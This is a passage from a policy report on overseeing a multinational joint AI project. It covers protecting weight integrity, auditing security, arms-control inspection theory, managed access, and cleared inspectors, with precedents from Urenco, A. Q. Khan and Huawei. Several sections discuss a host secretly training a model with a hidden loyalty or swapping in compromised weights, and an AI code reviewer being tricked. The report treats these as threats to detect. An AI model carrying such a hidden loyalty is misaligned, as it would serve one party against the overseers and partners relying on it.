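- what their models can do, including models that only staff use
- who uses the models, for what purpose and with how much computing power
- the rules the developers trained the models to follow, and how well the models follow them
- the safeguards against a coup and the project's own assessment of the risk

Where publication would be unsafe, the report proposes sharing the information with several trusted groups: a significant number of the project's employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. There must be several because a single recipient, such as a president, might be part of the plot and suppress the reports. Independent auditors would also check that the information was accurate and that the project had a good reason for anything it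 left out.

This fallback would be harder to run across nine countries. Excluding the project's employees, the list has three kinds of recipient, so there would be at least 27 groups, any of which could leak. But most of the recommended information is much less useful to a thief than weights or methods. Learning that a model can find serious flaws in banking software might encourage a rival state, but it would not show the rival how to build one. The members could reasonably share such findings widely while limiting the underlying evidence to a few auditors.

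### Protecting the model from its own managers

Some security measures make oversight easier. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on sabotage and secret loyalties, uses the standard distinction between confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the weights or other secrets, and integrity, which means that nobody can alter the system without authorisation. Overseers benefit directly from integrity. Auditors cannot rely on logs that the project's staff can edit, and earlier test results may be worthless if an engineer can replace the weights unnoticed.

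Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting integrity with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. They also suggest that developers sign the versions of a model saved during training and verify where each one came from, to prevent someone from secretly training a compromised model and swapping it in. A project that wanted to keep out foreign spies would need most of these measures anyway.

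Ordinary security may still fail against the people in charge. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override controls, pass off unusual access as legitimate business and influence internal reviews. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior executives. It suggests dividing development between separate teams and having several people review all the code used to develop a model. The reviewers could come from different member states, as with the two-person rule for the weights.

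For each control, the members should ask whether the head of the project or the host government, acting alone, could switch it off. If so, the control may stop a thief but gives the partners little protection. Forethought concedes that many of these measures could slow the work, and managers under pressure will be tempted to drop them.

### Auditing the defences

The claim that the weights are well protected is the most awkward to check, because a thorough report would show an attacker which locks, devices and procedures to try first. An auditor searching for a hidden loyalty sees training methods only incidentally, but a security auditor is looking for the weaknesses themselves. Brundage and colleagues list detailed security documentation, along with model weights, among the sensitive assets that audits could expose.

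Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In 2005 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force that considered how far the agency could withhold security information for this reason, under what it called a "compilation or mosaic approach". A complete audit puts such facts in one document, so an attacker who obtained it would not have to collect them.

The commission deals with this by releasing different amounts of detail to different readers. The NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors* page explains that the public can read the cover letters of security inspections but not the details of the findings, which might help an adversary. The commission has also published totals, which for 2006 were 298 security inspections and 73 findings. Of those findings, 67 were of very low significance and six were of low to moderate significance.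 The commission sent more sensitive versions of the 2006 report separately.

A separate office, the Office of the Inspector General, checks the NRC's inspectors. Its *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) covered inspections at the country's 55 operating nuclear plants. It called the programme fundamentally robust, but found unclear guidance and redundant tasks, and noted that eight of the 24 qualified inspectors had less than a year's experience. It also reported that inspectors had identified hundreds of deficiencies since 2022. These details let readers judge the quality of the inspections without showing them how to attack a particular plant.

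A joint project could copy much of this, but reporting only totals would protect it less. An attacker can't work out which plant to target from a total of seventy-three findings across dozens of plants. If the project has only one weight enclave, however, a total of six serious findings must all be about that enclave. Even disclosing only that the defences had failed a test would give a rival state a reason to act before the project could repair them.

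The partners' specialists on the testing team could read the full results inside the project's buildings and send home only an overall judgement. The project could hold back news of a serious flaw until it had made the repair, but without a deadline, managers could leave the flaw unrepaired and keep quiet. Outside pressure can help. POGO (2008), an American watchdog group, reported that press coverage of a disastrous security test at a nuclear weapons laboratory led to improvements at other sites as well. The members should set a repair deadline for each serious flaw and require the testing team to inform every member government if the project misses it.

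## Why access that reassures one party can endanger another

Governments know this problem from arms control. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. This is collateral information, meaning anything an inspection reveals beyond what the inspectors came to check.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arming is expensive and both sides could save money. They argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere because the inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could allow such inspections. They quote a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough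 inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

### The bargain, step by step

The model has two states, an arming state that may build new weapons and a monitor that wants to know whether it is doing so. Over many rounds, they bargain over how to divide something both want, such as territory or influence.

In each round, the monitor either makes an offer or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or a weapons build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A rejection leads to conflict. After accepting, the arming state can still secretly spend money on weapons. If this attempt to arm succeeds, the state immediately reveals the new weapons and demands a larger share. If the attempt fails, the state can try again in the next round, unless the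 monitor has noticed. The monitor may miss a real attempt, but never gets a false alarm.

Without an agreement, the arming state arms when it can and keeps inspectors out because they would learn things that could help the monitor in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that the state is not trying to hide the arming, since the monitor already expects it. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence about what a state is doing.

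A deal can spare both sides these costs. The arming state promises not to arm, and the monitor gives it a larger share in return. If the monitor catches the state cheating, the deal ends and the state loses the larger share.

### How much detection a deal needs

In the simplest deal there are no inspections, and the monitor relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible only if

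δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next round | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of secret arming succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | Unknown |
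| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| S | What the two states gain in total from having a deal, and so the largest reward the monitor can offer | 3 |
| W − V | How much better off the arming state is with new weapons (W) than if the deal collapses before it has them (V) | 6 |

A party that cheats can lose the reward in two ways. Its attempt may succeed, which reveals the weapons and ends the deal (probability λ), or it may fail and the monitor may notice (probability τ(1 − λ)). The expression in square brackets is the sum of these two probabilities.

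With the example values, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 6, or 1.52. The left side is 0.9 × 3 × (0.3 + 0.7τ), or 0.81 + 1.89τ. The deal therefore works only if τ is at least 0.71 ÷ 1.89, about 0.38. If the monitor could catch only one attempt in five, the arming state would cheat, and the monitor would foresee this and offer nothing. (Coe and Vaynman assume shorter rounds, with smaller values of λ and k. The larger ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

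They call this minimum the transparency requirement. In the example it is well short of certainty, but it rises steeply if cheating works faster. If half of all attempts succeeded instead of 30%, the monitor would have to detect about 93% of the rest. It also rises with how much a cheater stands to gain. Limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than banning them completely, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a country that already has a hundred.

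### What opening the doors changes

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the arming state could keep adding access until the monitor was satisfied.

In practice, inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a conflict. The same example shows how this can ruin a deal. With δ at 0.9, the two states have a total of 10 to share over all future rounds. Suppose that without a deal they would enter a conflict that left the monitor with 6 and the arming state with 1, and destroyed the other 3. New weapons would raise the arming state's payoff from 1 to 7.

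The arming state can still throw inspectors out and arm openly after letting them in. With these numbers, that option is worth about 2.7 to it, so a deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves the monitor at most 7.3. If inspections raise the value of a conflict to the monitor from 6 to more than 7.3, the monitor does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is the resulting upper limit on openness.

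A missile factory that stands on its own might meet both requirements. Inspectors at the gate could catch half of all attempts to cheat, which is more than the deal needs, and they would learn little else, so their government's prospects in a war would hardly change. The two sides can bargain over the details of access, but there is a range of arrangements that both would accept.

Now suppose the banned work could take place in any room of a headquarters where officers also plan the country's defence. To catch enough cheating, the inspectors would have to search the whole building, and the war plans they saw would raise their government's prospects to 8. If the arming state restricted them to rooms it could safely show, they would catch only one attempt in five. No amount of access is both enough for the monitor and safe for the arming state, so the two make no deal, although both would be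 better off with one.

In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman consider a case where both states can arm and each can inspect the other. A deal then fails if opening up to inspection is too dangerous for either state.

### Evidence from three negotiations

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his security. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest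 request would endanger the regime.

American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's fears, but the conclusion about the war is more speculative because the United States also wanted to remove him.

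Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, so only inspectors inside them could have verified a limit. Britain resisted such inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. Ministers worried especially about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany. If the French saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", they might stop relying on the promise.

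The talks on intermediate-range missiles failed at first but later produced a treaty. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the United States wanted to ban, and the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike from outside.

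The solution was an X-ray device at the factory exit. As Coe and Vaynman describe, it measured the second stage through the missile's canister, which distinguished the two types without revealing other details of the SS-25. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but considered the remaining risk acceptable. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

Soviet leaders had also reconsidered why their generals opposed inspections, and concluded that the generals were mostly trying to hide disorganisation and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the army but hardly change the balance of power. A joint project's security office might have the same motive, so someone outside its management should be able to read the secret reasons for each refusal of access.

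These cases support the model, though Coe and Vaynman chose them and other explanations are possible. They note that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. On this point, *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more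 unrelated secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

Missile silos are easy to inspect because they are large, stay in one place and have few civilian counterparts. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets that an inspection could expose.

Daley places the large data centres that train AI somewhere between these. They are big, use a great deal of power and depend on a few suppliers, so they are hard to hide. But the same chips can serve ordinary research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes, and an outsider cannot tell which by looking at the building. In a joint project, counting the chips would be a little like counting silos, but checking whether the model has a secret loyalty would be more like inspecting the biotechnology factory, because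 the evidence is mixed in with nearly all the project's methods.

Sometimes negotiators can avoid the problem by changing what they limit. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but it would have required inspections that neither really wanted. Once they could count launch silos and submarines by satellite, they limited those instead of the missiles inside, as Coe and Vaynman recount. The members of a joint project could base some of their rules on things that partners can observe for themselves, such as the number and power consumption of the data centres. This would help them find an undeclared site, but not a forbidden training run at a declared one.

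### Partners instead of rivals

In a joint project, the host would correspond to the arming state and its partners to the monitor. Cheating would mean secretly breaking the members' rules, for example by training the model to favour the host. Opening up would mean showing code, data and logs to the partners.

The biggest difference is that the partners own part of what they inspect. If the Dutch government leaked a valuable training method, a rival state would gain and the Dutch would lose along with everyone else. So the Dutch would have their own reason to accept limits on what their inspectors took home, and the host would have less to fear from them than Saddam had from the United States.

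The remaining danger comes from foreign spies working in a partner's capital, whom the model does not include. The safe amount of access would then depend less on the partners' intentions than on how many of them hold copies and how well they protect their computers and vet their staff. This is good for oversight, because a state can improve its security more easily than it can convince a rival of its goodwill.

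The host's control of the site makes the problem worse. Sole control of the most capable AI would be so valuable that the gain from cheating (W − V) could be far larger than in most arms agreements. Cheating could also be quick, since altering a finished model takes much less computing power than training a new one. The larger gain and the speed both mean that the partners need more detection.

One assumption in the original formula makes it understate how much detection a joint project needs. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state reveals its new weapons as soon as it has them, which ends the deal. A host that had given the model a secret loyalty would hide it, and could keep receiving the partners' money, chips and talent while the model served its interests. Because the host would keep its reward after succeeding, the first λ inside the square brackets disappears. With the same example values,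 the partners would have to detect about 80% of unfinished attempts instead of 38%.

To use a kill switch effectively, the other parties would have to detect cheating in time. The threat is strong against a host still preparing to cheat, but weak against one that has already copied the weights to a computer elsewhere.

The partnership might also end. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought is an interim arrangement, and its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. A government that expected those talks to fail would have a reason to remember every method its inspectors saw. The same proposal lists threats that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or starting a rival project. Governments that had threatened each other before joining would probably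 keep some secrets afterwards.

Much of the model therefore still applies, in a milder form. A refusal from the security office is still weak evidence of cheating, and beyond some point, more access adds risk faster than reassurance. The members can make access safer by keeping unrelated secrets away from the places and records that inspectors need to see. If the host's military used the same machines as the joint project, every inspection of the project would also be an inspection of the military.

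The prediction that there will be no deal fits a joint AI project less well. In the arms-control cases, states that could not agree on inspections went on arming. A country that refused to join an AI project over poor access might simply be shut out of the technology, so smaller partners could sign even if their access was too weak to catch a dishonest host. The more likely failure is a project that goes ahead without enough oversight. The partners should settle the terms of access before they hand over their money and give up frontier training of their own, because they would have less bargaining power afterward.

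### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Proposals for AI agreements between rivals face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of its own plan.

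Daley argues that better technology can make agreement harder. His main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a certain size. AI tools that search chip records for an undeclared run can also extract other information from the same records. Even totals may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and publications, these totals may show when its next model is due. A state also has to consider what future tools could find in the data it hands over today.

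The result is a feedback loop. An inspected state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis helps the monitor detect cheating but also reduces how much access the other side can safely give.

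Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections mattered. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

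Daley does not measure how strong the feedback loop would be, and a new instrument can also help. In the missile talks, the X-ray device made agreement easier because it collected only what the inspectors needed. Software that draws more conclusions from a large store of records is more likely to have the effect Daley fears.

His main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that protecting secrets does not depend only on inspectors' promises to ignore them. The inspected party should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would have to test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Managed access applies a similar idea to human inspectors, letting the inspected party shield unrelated secrets as long as it still answers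 the compliance question. Cryptographic methods apply the idea to computer records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests an AI reviewer that reads a laboratory's code and reports only possible violations, but notes that it would be hard to ensure that the reviewer sees the right code and that nobody has tricked it.

Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering would work against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which fall far short of a complete monitoring system. In a joint project, a host that controlled the filter could also use it to remove evidence of its own cheating. The partners would need to examine the filter before anyone used it, and the host would need to see everything that came out of it.

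Daley also recommends that governments test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden, and that they state the remaining uncertainty openly. The members of a joint project could go further and write a detection standard into the treaty, such as a 90% chance that the partners detect any undeclared run using more than 1,000 chips within a month. The host could then refuse requests for more access than the standard requires, and the partners could treat a refusal of required access as a breach.

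## Cleared inspectors and managed access

The most familiar way to check a secret site is to send people into it. Cleared inspectors have passed security vetting and enter protected areas on behalf of an overseer, under secrecy rules. Unlike a sensor, they can ask further questions when something looks odd. But they may remember what they saw after they leave, so the rules must specify who may enter and what they may see.

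### From nomination to the door

Suppose the Dutch government wants to send a machine-learning engineer to check last month's training run. It nominates the engineer, and the host state decides whether to accept.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons, covers this step in its verification annex. The organisation that runs the treaty sends every member state the names of its inspectors. A state has 30 days to refuse anyone in writing, and the organisation proposes replacements if it needs them. After receiving notice of an inspection, a state cannot remove anyone from the team, which prevents it from waiting to see who is coming and then objecting to the best-qualified person.

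A state can still refuse the experts in advance. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said those inspectors made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that Iran had a formal right to do this.

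The host of a joint AI project could admit diplomats and refuse anyone able to read training code. To limit this, the members could agree on a pool of inspectors before the project starts and let the host refuse a fixed share of nominees without explanation, perhaps three in ten. For any further refusal, the host would have to show its evidence to security officers from several member states. The nominating country is best placed to vet its nominees, since it holds the records on its own citizens, but the host could reasonably ask to see how thorough the checks were.

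Under the SL5 draft, the Dutch engineer would enter with an escort and without a phone or camera. The engineer would read code and logs on the project's own terminals, and someone would check the notes before they left the building. If the treaty assigned this check to an official from a third member state, neither the host nor the Netherlands could decide alone what counted as a secret.

### What the host may cover

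Once inspectors are inside, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to inspect, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a particular area.

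In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This combination of a right to hide things and a duty to address the inspectors' suspicions is called managed access.

Nuclear inspectors work under a similar rule. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how it applies under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's rights. The state must declare in advance which access it wants to manage and why. If it cannot let inspectors take samples where they want, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to answer the same question.

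In an AI project, the host might hide the settings that made a training run efficient but show which datasets went into it, who approved them and the instructions given to the model. It could also limit how many records the inspectors opened. If the project had 200 training runs on file, ten of them with falsified records, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 66% chance of opening at least one of the ten. If the host had falsified only one record, the chance would be 10%. Random selection is therefore a good defence against routine cheating but would probably miss a single secret run.

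Managed access works less well in a search for hidden loyalties, because the few lines of code that the host wants to hide may be the ones that make the model loyal to the host. A few inspectors would probably have to read everything, and protection would have to come from limiting their number and what they could take out.

### When the host refuses

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can make inspectors wait up to 108 hours after they reach the country before they enter the site. Inspectors can monitor the site's exits in the meantime. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but an AI project could replace a model in minutes. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes, no state has ever used this right, so nobody knows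 how well it would work against a state determined to cheat.

Nuclear inspectors more often meet partial refusals. According to Durst and colleagues, if a plant conceals too much, inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter can then go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Inspectors typically announce another visit once everyone has agreed on the limits on access.

Referring a dispute to a governing board would not help much in MacAskill's project, because the United States would both host the project and hold 52% of the votes. The consequences of a refusal should therefore follow without a vote. If, after say 48 hours, the inspectors still did not have the access they were due, they would tell every member government that they could not verify the run. Each partner could then withhold its next payment until the inspectors were given access.

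### The centrifuge partners and A. Q. Khan

The closest precedent for secrecy in a joint project is Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to 3–5% fuels power stations, and at around 90% it can be used in a bomb. Because centrifuges can produce both, the partners kept the designs secret, and all three had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see them.

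Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch contractor to Urenco, in 1972. According to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, FDO gave him secret documents to translate after a misunderstanding. The file gives his clearance as "restricted" in one passage and "secret" in another. Either way, nobody told the partners' joint committee, which had to approve him, and a security officer later had to retire because of it.

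Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He also had access to the production area at Almelo, where people saw him carrying a writing pad. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. Plant officials had him moved back to FDO's laboratory after catching him with secret documents that were not part of his work, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*.

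Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 and kept asking former colleagues and contractors for information. A Dutch official told Time that Khan had also compiled a complete list of the plant's subcontractors and suppliers. Pakistan used the list for its purchasing and bought 6,200 steel tubes that were probably for centrifuges. Pakistan had little industry of its own, so it needed the supplier list as well as the centrifuge designs, even though such a list might look harmless by comparison.

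British officials saw no reason to think Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. He may have decided to do so only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. If so, he would have passed even careful vetting in 1972, and only regular re-checks could have caught the change.

In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1979), the British MP Tam Dalyell complained that senior people in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before telling their partners in London and Bonn. He argued that if Britain had known earlier, it might have understood why Pakistan wanted specialised inverters and might have stopped the sales. These inverters supply centrifuge motors with current at the right frequency.

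Embarrassment may not have been the only reason for the delay. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the 'Islamic' nuclear bomb* (2016), an article from the Dutch Socialist Party (SP), reports that former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the CIA had asked Dutch intelligence not to intervene. The party was campaigning for the colleague who reported Khan and was himself detained. If Lubbers was right, an ally outside the partnership helped keep information from two of its members.

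The joint committee reviewed the rules in September 1979 and found them adequate in principle. It agreed that the three countries' security authorities should report regularly on whether people were following them. The Dutch had not yet given the committee their report on the affair. By January 1980 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had a copy, but she told parliament that she had received it in confidence and could not discuss the detailed findings (Hansard, 1980). The Dutch government sent the report to its parliament on 29 February, and Britain promised its MPs a translation (Hansard, 1980).

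A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In 2004 he admitted leaking nuclear secrets to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Khan's case shows how much one person can take from a joint project by reading, asking questions and writing things down. He worked for a contractor and never inspected anything, so the case is not an argument against inspectors in particular. It also suggests that the treaty should require a member that discovers a possible leak to tell one named security officer in each of the other governments within days, even if its own investigation is still going on.

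### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

While the partners were dealing with Khan, they had to decide how much of the same plants to show the IAEA. A former safeguards official recalls in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo and were turned away. They could count the cylinders of uranium outside, but could not rule out that the centrifuges were enriching it further than the Dutch had declared.

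The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, described in Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, ended the argument over access, which had gone on for more than a decade. The project began in November 1980 and brought together six countries with centrifuge technology (the three Urenco partners, the United States, Japan and Australia) and two inspectorates, the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom.

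The Urenco partners could not agree among themselves. In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, which draws on released government documents, Walker (2017) reports that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo. Walker finds some reason to think that the partnership delayed an agreement, but considers the final result better than one the Dutch would have reached alone. A joint AI project should expect similar disagreements, since the member that hosts a site and the members that share its secrets face different risks.

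In February 1983 the group settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors arrive without warning between four and 14 times a year, and the plant normally has to let them into the centrifuge hall within two hours. The operator therefore has time to cover a display but presumably not to rebuild the pipework.

Inside the plant, inspectors look for unreported equipment and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. They also compare the pipes with reference photographs, because a plant would have to reconnect its centrifuges to make weapons material efficiently. They never see the most sensitive parts, the rotors and bearings, which stay inside closed casings. The photographs remain at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing.

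The inspectors also needed to measure the uranium in the pipes without learning how well the centrifuges worked. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains that the group recommended a "go/no-go" instrument that checks only whether the enrichment is below 20%, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium.

The arrangement succeeded because the inspectors had a narrow question to answer and could do so without seeing the machines' most sensitive parts. But it left open another route to highly enriched uranium. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, point out that a plant could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to a permitted level and send it to a secret site for further enrichment. Reaching 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, so the secret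 site could be small.

The IAEA later began to close this gap with random inspections and an electronic "mailbox". Operators file their declarations in the mailbox before they know whether an inspector is coming, so they cannot change them once they find out. A joint AI project could copy this by having its managers declare each training run before it starts. It should also expect its first rules to miss something, such as a short round of extra training on a finished model.

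### Reading Huawei's code

British officials tried something closer to software auditing when British telephone networks began to use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances examined its products and the source code it kept secret from competitors. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff.

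In 2013 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll but created an oversight board in 2014. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its members came from government, telecoms companies and Huawei. Each year the board commissioned an audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and published a report.

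Those reports became much more critical over time. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, and in 2019 it reported further serious defects in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the earlier ones. It attributed the defects to poor engineering, and the government's cyber security specialists did not believe the Chinese state was behind them. The reports described these problems without explaining how to break into any particular product.

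For years the centre's staff could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in Britain's networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into working software did not give consistent results. AI inspectors would face the same problem. A joint project would need to solve it before inspections began, by making its training process record exactly which code and data produced each model.

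Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, since Britain could ban its equipment. In 2020 the government decided to remove that equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions threatened the company's chip supply. Partners in a joint AI project who had given up their own frontier training could not drop their supplier so easily.

### Forty-five people with good memories

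A foreign intelligence service could recruit an inspector, just as it could recruit an employee. Suppose each of MacAskill's nine founders sends five inspectors, and each of the 45 has an independent 1% chance of being recruited in any year. The chance that none is recruited in a given year is 0.99^45, or 64%, so the chance of at least one recruit is 36% a year and about 90% over five years.

| People who know the secrets | Chance of at least one recruit in a year |
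|---|---|
| 9 | 9% |
| 18 | 17% |
| 45 | 36% |
| 135 | 74% |

The 1% figure is an assumption. At 0.1% the yearly chance for 45 inspectors would be about 4%, and at 3% it would be about 75%. The risks are also not fully independent, because a spy who stole one country's vetting files could look for weaknesses in all five of that country's inspectors at once.

Inspectors would add few recruits to those the project should already expect among its own staff. If it had 1,000 employees with the same 1% annual risk, it should expect about ten recruits a year among them, and fewer than one every two years among the inspectors. However, an inspector may be more valuable to recruit, because someone who checks the whole project sees more of it than most engineers do.

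Cutting each country's team from five to two would lower the yearly chance that a foreign service recruits at least one inspector to 17%, but it would leave fewer specialists to search an enormous amount of code. The members could instead limit what a recruit can do. Inspectors who have no unaided access to the weights cannot copy them, and those who work in pairs of different nationalities cannot easily tamper with a machine unseen. With 22 fixed pairs, the chance that a foreign service recruits both inspectors in any pair in a given year is about 0.2%.

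Working in pairs does not stop an inspector from reading a training method beside an honest colleague and writing it down later at home. The project can replace a stolen key, but the damage from a leaked method shrinks only as the method becomes outdated or others discover it for themselves. Besides limiting the methods that will stay valuable longest to a small group, the project could delay access to some records until they have lost part of their value, if the check can wait.

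### Inspectors who grow too close

Inspectors who spend years at one site may come to depend on the people they are checking, for information, company and perhaps their next job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted some of this risk. It has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. They know the plant well enough to notice changes that a visitor might miss.

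Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move from an auditor to a company they might have audited, or from such a company to an auditor. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. In a joint project, all the members could pay the inspectors from a common fund that the host could not cut on its own.

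Rotation is the obvious remedy, but it increases the number of people who know the secrets. If the project replaced all 45 inspectors every three years, 135 people would have held the job after nine years. If former inspectors were as easy to recruit as serving ones, the chance that at least one would be recruited in a given year would double to 74%. A better compromise might be to move inspectors between sites and tasks but keep them in the service for longer.

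### Inspectors who know but cannot tell

An inspector might find a violation but not be allowed to report it, and a minister who learned of it might be as constrained as Thatcher was in 1980. The usual answer is to write two reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. The inspected company could correct factual errors but would have no undue influence over the conclusions.

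In a joint project, the host might argue that even the inspectors' summary reveals sensitive information. The members could prevent this by agreeing in advance on wording that nobody may censor. For each rule, the inspectors would report that the project complied, that it did not, or that they could not tell. Each answer would carry less than two bits of information, far too little to reveal a training method. The inspectors would send the summary to all the member governments at the same time, and each inspector would sign separately so that any dissent was visible.

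A parliament given a verdict this short would know that inspectors had found a violation but not how serious it was. It would have to take a great deal on trust, and it would need a few cleared members who could read the full report. Still, it would know more than British MPs did during the four years when nobody told them that anything was wrong.

### Asking the staff

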